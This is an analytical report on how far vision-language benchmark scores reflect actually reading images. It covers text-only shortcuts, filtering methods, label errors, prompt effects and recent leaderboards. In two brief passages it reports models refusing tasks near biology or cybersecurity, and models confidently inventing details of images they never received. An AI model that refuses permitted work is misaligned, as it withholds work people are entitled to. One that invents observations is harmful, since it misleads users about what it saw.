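Even if a benchmark's answers follow no pattern, a model may know them from training. Brown and colleagues' stress test deliberately subtracts this prior knowledge, so finding knowledge shortcuts requires a separate check. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the visual question "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and suggests asking instead for the capital of the area highlighted in the image, so that the model has to look.

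Exam questions are especially easy to answer without the image, because they test knowledge that is also in textbooks. One MMMU item shows a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, stated that the Grange was a farmers' organisation and correctly chose "Western farmers". Another item asks for the order of the five stages of a viral infection shown in a figure. The model replied that it could not see the image and picked the standard order, which was also correct.

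Chen and colleagues tested 22 text-only models on six benchmarks without the images. Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, compared with 22.1% for random guessing, and the version of the model that accepts images scored only 44.4% with them. For 57.2% of ScienceQA questions, at least six of the eight strongest text-only models answered correctly.

Some of this success may come from contamination. Chen and colleagues estimate how much a VLM picked up while learning to use images by subtracting the score of its underlying language model from the VLM's score without images. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without the images and 44.8% with them, while its language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%. Chen and colleagues treat the 17.9-point gap as leakage. But Mixtral scored 35.1% when they added two worked examples to its prompt to reduce refusals. That narrows the gap to 8.5 points, so about half of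 the apparent leakage could be due to Mixtral's refusals and badly formatted replies.

### Two filters from 2024

Chen and colleagues built MMStar from the same six benchmarks. Eight text-only models attempted 22,401 questions, and the team kept the 11,607 that at most two models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 questions that needed the image and covered six abilities equally. They balanced the difficulty by checking how many of 16 VLMs answered each question correctly.

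A filter like this also removes questions that models answer correctly by luck. If eight models guessed independently among four options, at least three would be right on about 32% of questions. The actual filter removed 48%, so luck could account for a good part of that. Losing these questions does little harm when there are plenty, but the number removed is a poor measure of how many had shortcuts.

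The 22 text-only models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on the finished benchmark, where random guessing scores 24.6%. Many of the scores below chance probably reflect refusals to answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that the smallest model did best because it refused least often. Refusals also inflate the measured gain from seeing the images. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with images, a gain of 43.6 points, which implies a score of 13.5% without them. Its gain over random guessing would be 32.5 points.

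Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, filtered MMMU in a similar way but asked each model every question ten times, which reduces the effect of lucky guesses. They used four open text-only models and dropped a question if at least three of them answered it correctly more than five times. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 in each of 30 subjects.

MMMU-Pro then raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the extra options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them twice. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730. Finally, annotators took a photo or screenshot of each question, so that a model has to read the question from the image. The overall score is the average of the scores on the ordinary ten-option version and the image version.

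| Version | Random guessing | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation questions | 22.1% | 69.1% |
| After the text-only filter, four options | 24.9% | 64.7% |
| Ten options | 12.8% | 54.0% |
| Ten options, as screenshots | 12.4% | 49.7% |

Random guessing earns more than 10% because some questions have fewer than ten options. The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score much more than the filter did, partly because they make random guesses less likely to be right. If GPT-4o knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would score 64.7% with four options and 59.0% with ten. Its actual score with ten was 54.0%. The remaining five-point drop suggests that it had been ruling out weak options, or that some of the new ones were hard to tell from the correct answer. Yue and colleagues' top human score of 85.4% is an estimate based on the original MMMU results, because they did not retest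 people on the new version.

### Stronger models without the images

The text-only filters remove only questions that models from 2024 could answer without images, and later models can answer more. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. They used MMMU-Pro, two video benchmarks (Video-MME and Video-MMMU) and three medical or biological ones: VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for medical exams. They ran every question with and without its images, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. To get their 70–80% average, they divided each score without images by the score with images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

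On MMMU-Pro, three of these models correctly answered between 44.6% and 49.6% of the questions without seeing the images, despite the filter. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option benchmark, but Yue and colleagues raised the number of options to ten. The chance level is therefore 12.8%, or 24.9% if Asadi and colleagues used the four-option version. The scores are well above chance in either case.

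The 70–80% figure is a ratio that includes lucky guesses, so it can overstate how much a model knows without the images. The part of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used has only yes/no questions. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would appear to keep 62.5% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, the blind score was larger than the gain from the images. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32.1% blind and gained 36.7 points from the images on MicroVQA, and scored 37.9% blind and gained 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM.

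Asadi and colleagues' prompts may also have raised the blind scores. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompts required the model to select exactly one answer, so declining would have meant disobeying. The prompts also named the benchmark. Removing the name lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests the model had learned something about these datasets, from leaked items or similar questions.

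Models often describe images they were not given. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a "mirage" when it shows no sign of doubt. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories and sent them to models without images. On average, the models described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. When asked which celestial object an image showed, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. In a larger test, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% in 14 models.

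Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that models draw on hidden patterns when they behave as though an image were there, and switch to a more cautious strategy when told to guess. This is possible, but the experiment covers one model, and the added instruction also asked it to write a reason for its choice. Benchmark builders who look for shortcuts by asking a model to guess, as MicroVQA's makers did, will probably miss some, so a blind test should leave the original prompt unchanged.

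High blind scores are not universal, though Asadi and colleagues call them a systemic property of current benchmarks. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected questions on 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, including ChartQA, TextVQA and GQA. Six open models scored 40–69% with the images and 5–9% without. These models were smaller than those Asadi and colleagues tested, and scores this low suggest that they either had no options to choose from or declined to answer. Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write harder questions from the images alone. Models scored 1–9% blind on the new questions, but human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini wrote when it saw only the image.

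### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading VLMs, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

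Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the roughly 696,000 questions in *ReXVQA* from radiologists' written reports. They used GPT-4o to turn each report into bullet points and then into multiple-choice questions with four options. They did not give it the X-rays, to avoid errors from a model misreading them. Radiologists checked samples of the questions for accuracy and for whether they matched the images. The rules also required questions to call for radiological expertise and interpretation. But a question can meet all of these conditions and still have wrong options that a model trained on thousands of similar questions can rule out without the image.

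The small model learned such patterns from the benchmark's own training questions, so this is mostly a statistical shortcut, much like the one Brown and colleagues found in VSI-Bench. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the three radiology residents in Pal and colleagues' study answered questions on 200 cases without having practised on 100,000 similar ones. The best of them scored 77.27%, with a margin of error of about six points. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't establish skill at reading X-rays. It doesn't show that the leading VLMs ignored the X-rays, because those models had not had the same training.

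### Dropping every item that a model answers blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a repair called B-Clean, which anyone can apply to an existing benchmark:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each item that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed items and on the benchmark's training questions, if it has any, and remove whatever that model can answer too.
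4. Run the models on the remaining items with the images.

They applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, without the optional step. The first figures in the table are blind scores on all items:

| Benchmark | Model | Blind | With images, all items | With images, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (1,730 items, 428 after cleaning) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
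| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 items, 514 after cleaning) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (1,042 items, 240 after cleaning) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Cleaning removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but one correct blind answer is enough to remove an item, and some of those answers are lucky guesses. If three models know nothing and guess independently, all three miss a four-option item 0.75³ of the time, or about 42%, so cleaning would remove 58% of such items. With ten options, all three miss 0.9³ of the time, or about 73%, so cleaning would remove 27%. Cleaning removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro's items, and luck could explain most of that if the models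 had four options but only about a third if they had ten.

The models also answered many of the same items correctly. If their blind successes on MMMU-Pro had been unrelated, only about 250 items would have survived, and 428 did. Some items are evidently easier to answer blind than others, as one would expect if they have shortcuts, but models can also share a habit, such as preferring the longest option.

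B-Clean would remove more items by chance as more models were compared. Ten models guessing at random would remove 94% of four-option items and 65% of ten-option ones, even if the original test had no shortcuts. Asking each model several times and counting only the items it usually gets right, as Yue and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

Cleaning also lowers the scores on the items that remain. Suppose a model can read the answer from the image in 600 of 1,000 four-option items. On the other 400, it makes the same guess it would make without the image, and 100 of those guesses are right. It scores 70% with the images and 25% without. Cleaning removes the 250 items it answered correctly without the images, which include 150 it could also read from the image and 100 it could only guess. The model now gets 450 of the remaining 750 right, or 60%. Its ability to read images is unchanged,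 but its score has fallen by ten percentage points because its lucky guesses are gone.

A model that could read very few of the images would score below chance on a cleaned benchmark, which may have happened on MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version, while random guessing among the five options would earn about 20%. The models may well be poor at reading microscope images, but the cleaned set also contains the items on which their guesses fail, and we can't tell from the scores how much each cause contributed to the drop.

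On MMMU-Pro, the models correctly answered 67–73% of the items that none of them could answer without the image, so they must have been using the images there. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no lower on these items than on the full benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues also note that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes involve GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished 1.1 points apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM. The margin of error for each score is over four points, so the new order is no more reliable than the old one. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models left out of the cleaning.

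### Subtracting what chance would produce

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) accounted for lucky guesses when they audited MMStar. They ran three small models, InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5-nano, on each question with and without its image, and compared how many answered correctly. On 303 of the 1,500 questions (20.2%), the same number of models were right with and without the image, so the image gave no overall gain.

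Some of these ties would happen even if the blind answers had nothing to do with the questions. To find out how many, Degtiarev and colleagues used a permutation test. They randomly shuffled the records of which models got each question right without the image, using the same shuffle for all three models. This kept each model's overall blind score and the tendency of models to succeed together, but broke the link between each question and its blind result. They then counted the ties again and repeated the process 999 times.

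The shuffled data gave ties on 17.0% of questions on average, and no shuffle reached the observed 20.2%. The excess is 3.2 points, or about 48 questions. It was largest in mathematics (6.6 points) and in science and technology (7.5 points), where a model is most likely to know an answer already. Questions about the overall content of a picture showed no excess.

A tie also has several possible causes. On 164 of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image, which reflects difficulty, not shortcuts. All three answered correctly without the image on only 26. Calling 20.2% of MMStar answerable without the images would therefore be a serious mistake. The small excess suggests that the 2024 filter still works fairly well against models of this size, but Degtiarev and colleagues did not test any of the models Asadi and colleagues used.

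Refusals complicate the result. Without the images, GPT-5-nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of questions, InternVL3-8B on 20.5% and Ristretto-3B on 1.1%. The scoring program counts these replies as wrong, so a model that gives no answer seems to gain more from the image than one that guesses. When Degtiarev and colleagues left out GPT-5-nano, the share of ties rose from 20.2% to 34.4% and the excess from 3.2 to 7.7 points. The excess varied much less between sets of models than the share of ties did, but both depend on how often the models answer without the image. The method also has trouble with yes/no questions. On HallusionBench, a test built around visual illusions, it could not tell the questions designed to need the image from the rest.

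The same runs can reveal wrong labels. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same option, and it differed from the stored answer. Degtiarev and colleagues treat these label conflicts as candidates for review, because models often share mistakes. When two of the three models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the answers were shuffled across questions. Label conflicts were most common in questions about visual detail (14.4%), where small models may misread the same thing.

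### Whether a model uses the image it has

A high blind score shows that a model doesn't need the images to answer many of a benchmark's items, but not that it ignores the images when it has them. A historian who knows who supported the Grange could answer the cartoon question without seeing the cartoon, and might still look at it if it were there. The 70–80% figure therefore measures what the benchmarks can establish, since a model could keep that much of its accuracy whether or not it used the images.

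Finding out what a model does with an image requires other evidence. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while they answered questions with the images present. The researchers labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model said, without the image, that it could not answer. They excluded replies that fitted neither description.

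GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times without changing its meaning. For the same image, one wording sometimes produced a mirage-like reply and another did not. These pairs were used to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally to predict whether its reply will be mirage-like. If the probe beats 50% on new examples, those numbers carry information about the type of reply.

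The basic probe reached 72.2% for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen across three benchmarks. A classifier given only the text of the replies reached 64.9% and 52.2%, so the models' internal states added a little information. Another probe, which used the difference between the internal states with and without the image, reached 91.8% and 77.4%. These higher scores are less impressive because Ben-Levi and colleagues had also defined the labels by comparing replies with and without the image.

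The probes worked best on VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model relies on the text and ignores visual information. In the second, it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. As evidence, they report that GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the questions with mirage-like replies on VQA-RAD as needing the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro. If they are right, rewriting questions would help only against the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis, because differences between three benchmarks could have many other causes.

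The labels are the main weakness. A model that knows an answer from its training and also finds it in the image may give much the same reply with and without the image, and the rule would label that reply mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe a mirage directly when the image is present and that their findings are correlational. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds that they never tested the models with a wrong image. A wrong image shows more directly than a missing one whether a model uses the picture, because a model that does should change its answer or object to the image. The paired pictures in the balanced VQA dataset allow the same kind of check.

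## Reading a reported score

In September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models independently of their makers, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on MMMU-Pro with a score of 90.64%. Before deciding what such a number supports, a reader needs six facts about the test:

| What to look up | Claude Fable 5.1 on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Chance level | 12.8% |
| Blind score | 44.6–49.6% for three older models |
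| Human score | 85.4%, an estimate based on the original MMMU |
| Number of items | 1,730, which gives a margin of error of ±1.4 points |
| Prompt and answer rules | Maximum reasoning effort, with other models answering after refusals |
| Date the items became public | 2023 in MMMU, 2024 with the extra options |

The chance level has little effect on a score this high. If a model answers a fraction k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest at random, its score is k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance level. For a score of 90.64% and a chance level of 12.8%, k is (0.9064 − 0.128) / (1 − 0.128), or about 89%. On a four-option test, the same correction would lower a score of 40% to 20%.

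Calculating the visual gain requires a blind score for the same model. If Fable 5.1's blind score were 50%, close to the best of the older models, its visual gain would be about 41 points. It would also have correctly answered at least 81% of the items it missed without the images, since the other items can contribute at most 50 of its 90.64 points. With a blind score of 60%, that figure would be at least about 77%. Even under these pessimistic assumptions, there is strong evidence that the model used the images, but text alone could account for more than half of the headline score.

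The confidence interval takes one line of arithmetic, using the formula given earlier:

1.96 × √(0.9064 × 0.0936 / 1,730) = 0.0137

The interval therefore runs from about 89.3% to 92.0%. It accounts for chance in the selection of test questions, but not for the effect of a different prompt or for errors in the stored answers.

Claude Opus 5 came second with 89.88%, or 1,555 correct answers to Fable 5.1's 1,568. Because both models answered the same questions, the significance of this 13-answer lead depends on how many questions only one of them got right. The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if there were fewer than about 44 such questions. Each model missed more than 160, so they would have to have missed nearly the same ones. A reader should treat the two as tied unless the item-level results show otherwise.

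The score is above both the human estimate and 85.2%, the ceiling implied by GPT-5.2's audit of MMMU-Pro. If the audit was right, Fable 5.1 must have matched at least 94 of the 256 answers that GPT-5.2 marked wrong. The model may have learned some of the benchmark's mistakes, but the main reason seems more likely to be that GPT-5.2 marked many correct answers wrong.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model often refuses tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, so Vals AI let two older Claude models answer in its place. Counting those tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on SRE Bench, which has no images, from 22.90% to 10.69%. MMMU-Pro has biology and medicine questions, so some of the 90.64% in the table's fifth row may come from the older models' answers.

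The dates matter because of contamination. MMMU's questions had been public for almost three years by then, so copies may well be in the training data. A blind test can't settle this, because a model may recognise the image, not just the question. New questions of the same kind, like those CharXiv introduced for older charts, would give better evidence.

### What is left after removing the easy and faulty items

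Yuan and colleagues built MMGist in June 2026 by applying several of these checks to whole benchmarks. Running one mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on their 18 benchmarks took 775 hours of GPU time, and they suspected that much of it was wasted. They filtered the items in three steps:

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| (All 18 benchmarks) | – | 23,250 |
| Answerable from the text | 9,465 (40.7%) | 13,785 |
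| Saturated | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Wrong answer, ambiguous question or unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the text filter, five inexpensive models from different companies answered each question eight times without its image. Yuan and colleagues removed an item if the models' average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for a yes/no question. Luck affects this filter less than B-Clean, which drops an item after a single correct guess. Even if each model repeated one random guess all eight times, the filter would remove only about 10% of four-option items. The worst benchmark by this measure was AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, on which the models averaged 66.7% without images. They averaged 51.2% on MMMU.

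Twelve models then answered each remaining item eight times with its image, and Yuan and colleagues removed every item with an average accuracy above 90%. By that standard, 49.7% of the original 23,250 items, or about 11,550, were saturated. This step removed 4,954 of them, so some 6,600 must already have been removed as answerable from text. About 70% of the items that models could answer without the image were therefore also too easy to tell the models apart. CountBench, a counting test, lost 74.1% of its remaining items, while ZeroBench, a deliberately difficult collection of visual puzzles, lost none.

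The last step was to find items that seemed harder than they were. Five rules flagged 5,477 suspicious items, such as those where most replies agreed on an answer other than the stored one. Five models judged each flagged item, saw one another's verdicts and judged again. People then reviewed every item that at least three of the models had judged faulty.

Of the 695 items that none of the twelve models had answered correctly, about 193 (27.8%) were defective. These were only about an eighth of the 1,569 faulty items Yuan and colleagues removed. The DatBench audit checked only items that every model failed, so its method would probably have missed most of the others.

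### Lower scores, nearly the same order

Yuan and colleagues ran 27 models on both the full pool and the filtered set. The average score fell by 20.3 points, from 62.0% to 41.7%, but the order hardly changed. These are seven of the models:

| Model | All items | Rank | Filtered items | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% | 1 | 65.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 74.4% | 2 | 60.1% | 2 |
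| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 5 | 49.8% | 8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 69.6% | 8 | 51.3% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.0% | 11 | 45.7% | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 18 | 30.3% | 22 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.5% | 26 | 24.0% | 27 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of their squared changes in rank. Here n is 27 and S is 50, so the correlation is 0.98.

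Both results occur because saturated items add about the same number of correct answers to every model's total. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, half of them so easy that every model gets 98% right. On the harder half, one model scores 60% and another 50%, so their overall scores are 79% and 74%. Removing the easy half lowers both scores by about 20 points and doubles the gap, but the better model stays ahead.

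So someone choosing between models could have used the old benchmarks, at least when the models were far apart. Filtering allows the same comparison with 69% fewer items. Yuan and colleagues also report that it improves discrimination between models by 78%, but this exaggerates the benefit. They measure discrimination as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the mean, and most of the increase comes from the lower mean. The standard deviation rose by about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points.

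A correlation of 0.98 also doesn't make close comparisons reliable. The 27 models range from very small open models to leading commercial ones, and any sensible test would put most of them in the right order. On the full pool, GPT-5 and the three models just behind it scored within 0.4 points of one another. On the filtered items, their scores spanned 4.3 points, and GPT-5 fell from first of the four to last. The changes in order that Asadi and colleagues found after cleaning with B-Clean also involved models with nearly equal scores.

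The 20-point drop matters much more to someone claiming that a model has an ability. On the two expert-knowledge benchmarks, MMMU and MMMU-Pro, the models averaged 72.9% on the full pool but 40.3% on the items that remained. For visual logic, which includes ZeroBench's puzzles, the average fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%, presumably because those benchmarks had fewer easy items. A claim that models of that generation could handle expert questions about images would have rested largely on questions that needed no image or that almost every model could answer.

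The filtered scores aren't the true ones either. Yuan and colleagues chose the items partly because models got them wrong, which guaranteed lower scores. A model that reads a simple diagram correctly has still read it, although they describe the easy items as having "inflated" the raw scores. The text filter also removes items that a model could have answered by looking at the image. A score of 40.3% describes performance on hard questions selected using a particular set of models in early 2026, and newer models will consistently answer some of those questions correctly.

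Even on the filtered set, one model can have several overall scores, depending on how the results are averaged. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 65.2% if each source benchmark counts equally, 66.8% if each of the seven abilities does, and 68.0% if each item does. That 2.8-point range is as wide as many of the leads that companies announce.

### Wording, options and answer format

In *DARE*, Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić (2024) measured how much scores changed when the same task was presented differently. They tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two open models, LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2, all now obsolete. People wrote questions about photographs, such as how many people in a picture are sitting, along with several right and wrong answers where possible. Sterz and colleagues could then ask the same question with three different sets of four options, and they gave a model credit only if it was right all three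 times.

On counting questions, Gemini's score fell from 57.2% to 36.4%. LLaVA's fell the most, by 33.6 points, from 45.2% to 11.6%. The correct answer was the same number each time, though the options might word it as "3" or "there are 3".

Part of each drop comes from guessing, since a model that guesses among four options will seldom be right three times in a row. If Gemini had known 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have scored 57% on one set of options and been right on all three for 44% of questions. Guessing therefore accounts for about 13 of the 21 points it lost, and the same calculation accounts for about half of LLaVA's drop. The rest is real inconsistency, so the drops are weaker evidence of it than they look.

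The answer format affected some models more than others. Idefics2 scored between 47% and 79% on the five categories when it replied with a letter, and 0% on all of them when it had to reply in JSON. GPT-4 and Gemini did slightly better on questions about culture when they replied in JSON. The wording of the instructions also affected scores. Across three prompts with the same content, Gemini averaged 71.6% on questions about the position of objects, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

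Sterz and colleagues also stopped telling the models that exactly one option was correct. On position questions that did have one correct option, Gemini averaged 50.0%, and people's accuracy fell from 96% in the ordinary version to 87%. An ordinary multiple-choice score therefore includes some credit for picking the most plausible option, which is easier than judging each option separately.

Option order is a related problem. Studies of text-only models disagree about whether models are swayed by an option's position or by its label, such as "A" or "1". MMBench, an older VLM benchmark, deals with position by asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time.

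Some of these effects persist in models from 2026. Interfaze, a company that ranks its own models first, reports the text and screenshot versions of MMMU-Pro separately. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 56.2% on the text version and 50.4% on the screenshots. Grok-4.3 scored only 1.5 points lower on the screenshots, and Gemini 3 Flash only 0.8 points lower. A ranking by the text version alone would therefore favor Claude Sonnet 5. Vals AI's top four scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,730, which suggests that it ran one version rather than averaging the two.

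Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers, can also change a score. Yuan and colleagues ran five models on MMGist at low, medium and high effort. From low to high, the average score rose from 38.9% to 49.1% on science and mathematics, but only from 59.2% to 60.7% on visual perception. A company that tests its own model at high effort and a rival's at medium could create a lead of several points on some benchmarks.

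Tools also raise scores. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.9% on CharXiv's reasoning questions without tools and 93.5% with them, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.5% and 89.9%. The gap between the two models is 8.4 points without tools and 3.6 with them, so a reported lead means little unless both models were tested under the same condition.

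For small open models, the rules for extracting an answer can affect the score more than all of this. In Hasan and Lwowski's test, one change to the scoring program lowered a model's score by 22 points. Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem by giving every model the same prompt, which asked for the final answer in a marked box, and using the same program to read the answers. That makes the comparison even, though it may still penalise a model that is bad at following the format.

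### Scores of the latest models

The MMMU-Pro scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, which gives independent scores for models from late 2026. The one exception is Fable 5.1's score, which comes from Vals AI. Scores on other benchmarks come from Google DeepMind's published comparisons of its Gemini 4 models with competitors.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | LVBench | Chartography | Blueprint-Bench 2 | MKA |
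|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 89% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 87.6% | 75.1% | – | 52.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 71.0% | 49.7% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 89.0% | 73.5% | – | 56.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89% | – | 72.5% | 58.6% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | – | 71.6% | 54.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 83.7% | 66.3% | 51.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.6% | – | 46.2% | 41.9% | – |

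Fable 5.1 already has a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the improvements.

MMMU-Pro is close to its ceiling. GPT-4o scored about 52% on it in 2024. The leading models from three companies are now within about three points of each other and above the human estimate, and Vals AI has moved the benchmark to its archive. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and the two Gemini models at medium effort, so the order of these three models is uncertain.

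CharXiv scores are also close to the maximum. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* reports that the model beat the human score of 80.5% on the reasoning questions. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives a score of 88.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025, almost the same as Fable 5's score without tools six months later. Fable 5's 93.5% with tools leaves little room for improvement, given that some of the stored answers are wrong. Scores also rose quickly toward the maximum on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or menu on a screen. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI's score rose from 76.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% with GPT-6 Astra. Scores on LVBench, which uses long videos, are near 90% as well.

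Models still have room to improve on Chartography, Blueprint-Bench 2 and MKA (Multimodal Knowledge Agent). Blueprint-Bench 2 scores measure similarity, not the share of questions answered correctly, so 58.6% there can't be compared with 58.6% on a multiple-choice test. MKA, which Google introduced in November 2026, isn't a VQA benchmark either. *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) describes it as a test of how agents reason across visually complex tasks. An agent has to read material such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans and produce the document a professional would. Google built the test and its own model leads on it, which is a reason to wait for independent scores. However, Google's table also shows GPT-6.2 Sol ahead on Chartography.

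A model that scores near the top of a saturated test can be well behind on one that is not saturated. Fable 5.1 has the highest MMMU-Pro score in the table, 90.64%, but on Chartography it trails GPT-6 Astra by 25 points and Claude Opus 5.5, from its own developer, by 20. Google ran or collected those comparisons, and refusals or a low effort setting might have hurt Fable 5.1. If the gap is real, readers could not have detected it from the MMMU-Pro score, however carefully they interpreted it.

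## Testing several steps of reasoning with one question

A benchmark score corrected for guessing, shortcuts and bad labels measures roughly how often a model reads the right answer from a picture, but not how much reasoning it did to reach that answer. A common objection to VQA benchmarks is that static questions cannot test multi-step reasoning at all. This objection combines two claims that need different evidence.

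*Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (2024) claims that the benchmarks of the time used questions with a limited number of reasoning steps and mixed reasoning with knowledge of the world. The point about steps fits the VQA dataset, where many questions ask only for a colour or a sport, but not CLEVR, whose generator could set the number of steps.

The other claim is that a final answer is poor evidence of the steps behind it. A benchmark that records only the final answer cannot show whether a model worked through the problem, even if its questions are longer.

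### What ten steps do to a score

Suppose a question takes ten steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the model completes the whole chain 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. On a four-option test, it also guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions where the chain broke:

0.599 + 0.401 × 0.25 = 0.699

The model scores about 70%, and one in seven of its correct answers is a lucky guess after a mistake. Very different models would get the same score:

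| Model | Reaches the answer without guessing | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time | 60% | 70% |
| Never fails at nine steps, but gets the tenth right 60% of the time | 60% | 70% |
| Remembers 60% of the answers from training and takes no steps | 60% | 70% |

A developer would want to fix each of these models differently, but can't tell from the score which model produced it. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice would remove most lucky guesses, and all three models would then score about 60%.

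Long chains also magnify small improvements. If the first model's accuracy on each step rose from 95% to 99%, its score would rise from 70% to 93%. A large gain on a multi-step benchmark may therefore come from slightly fewer errors in reading or arithmetic, without any new ability to reason.

### Fixed questions that need many steps

The strongest reply to the complaint about short questions is that benchmark makers can write longer ones. ZeroBench, from 2025, has 100 hand-written questions and 334 easier sub-questions. All 20 models tested in the original evaluation scored 0% on the main questions.

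Models have made progress since then. In July 2026, Kimi (2026), the model team of the Chinese lab Moonshot, published ZeroBench scores for its K3 model and four competitors:

| Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% |
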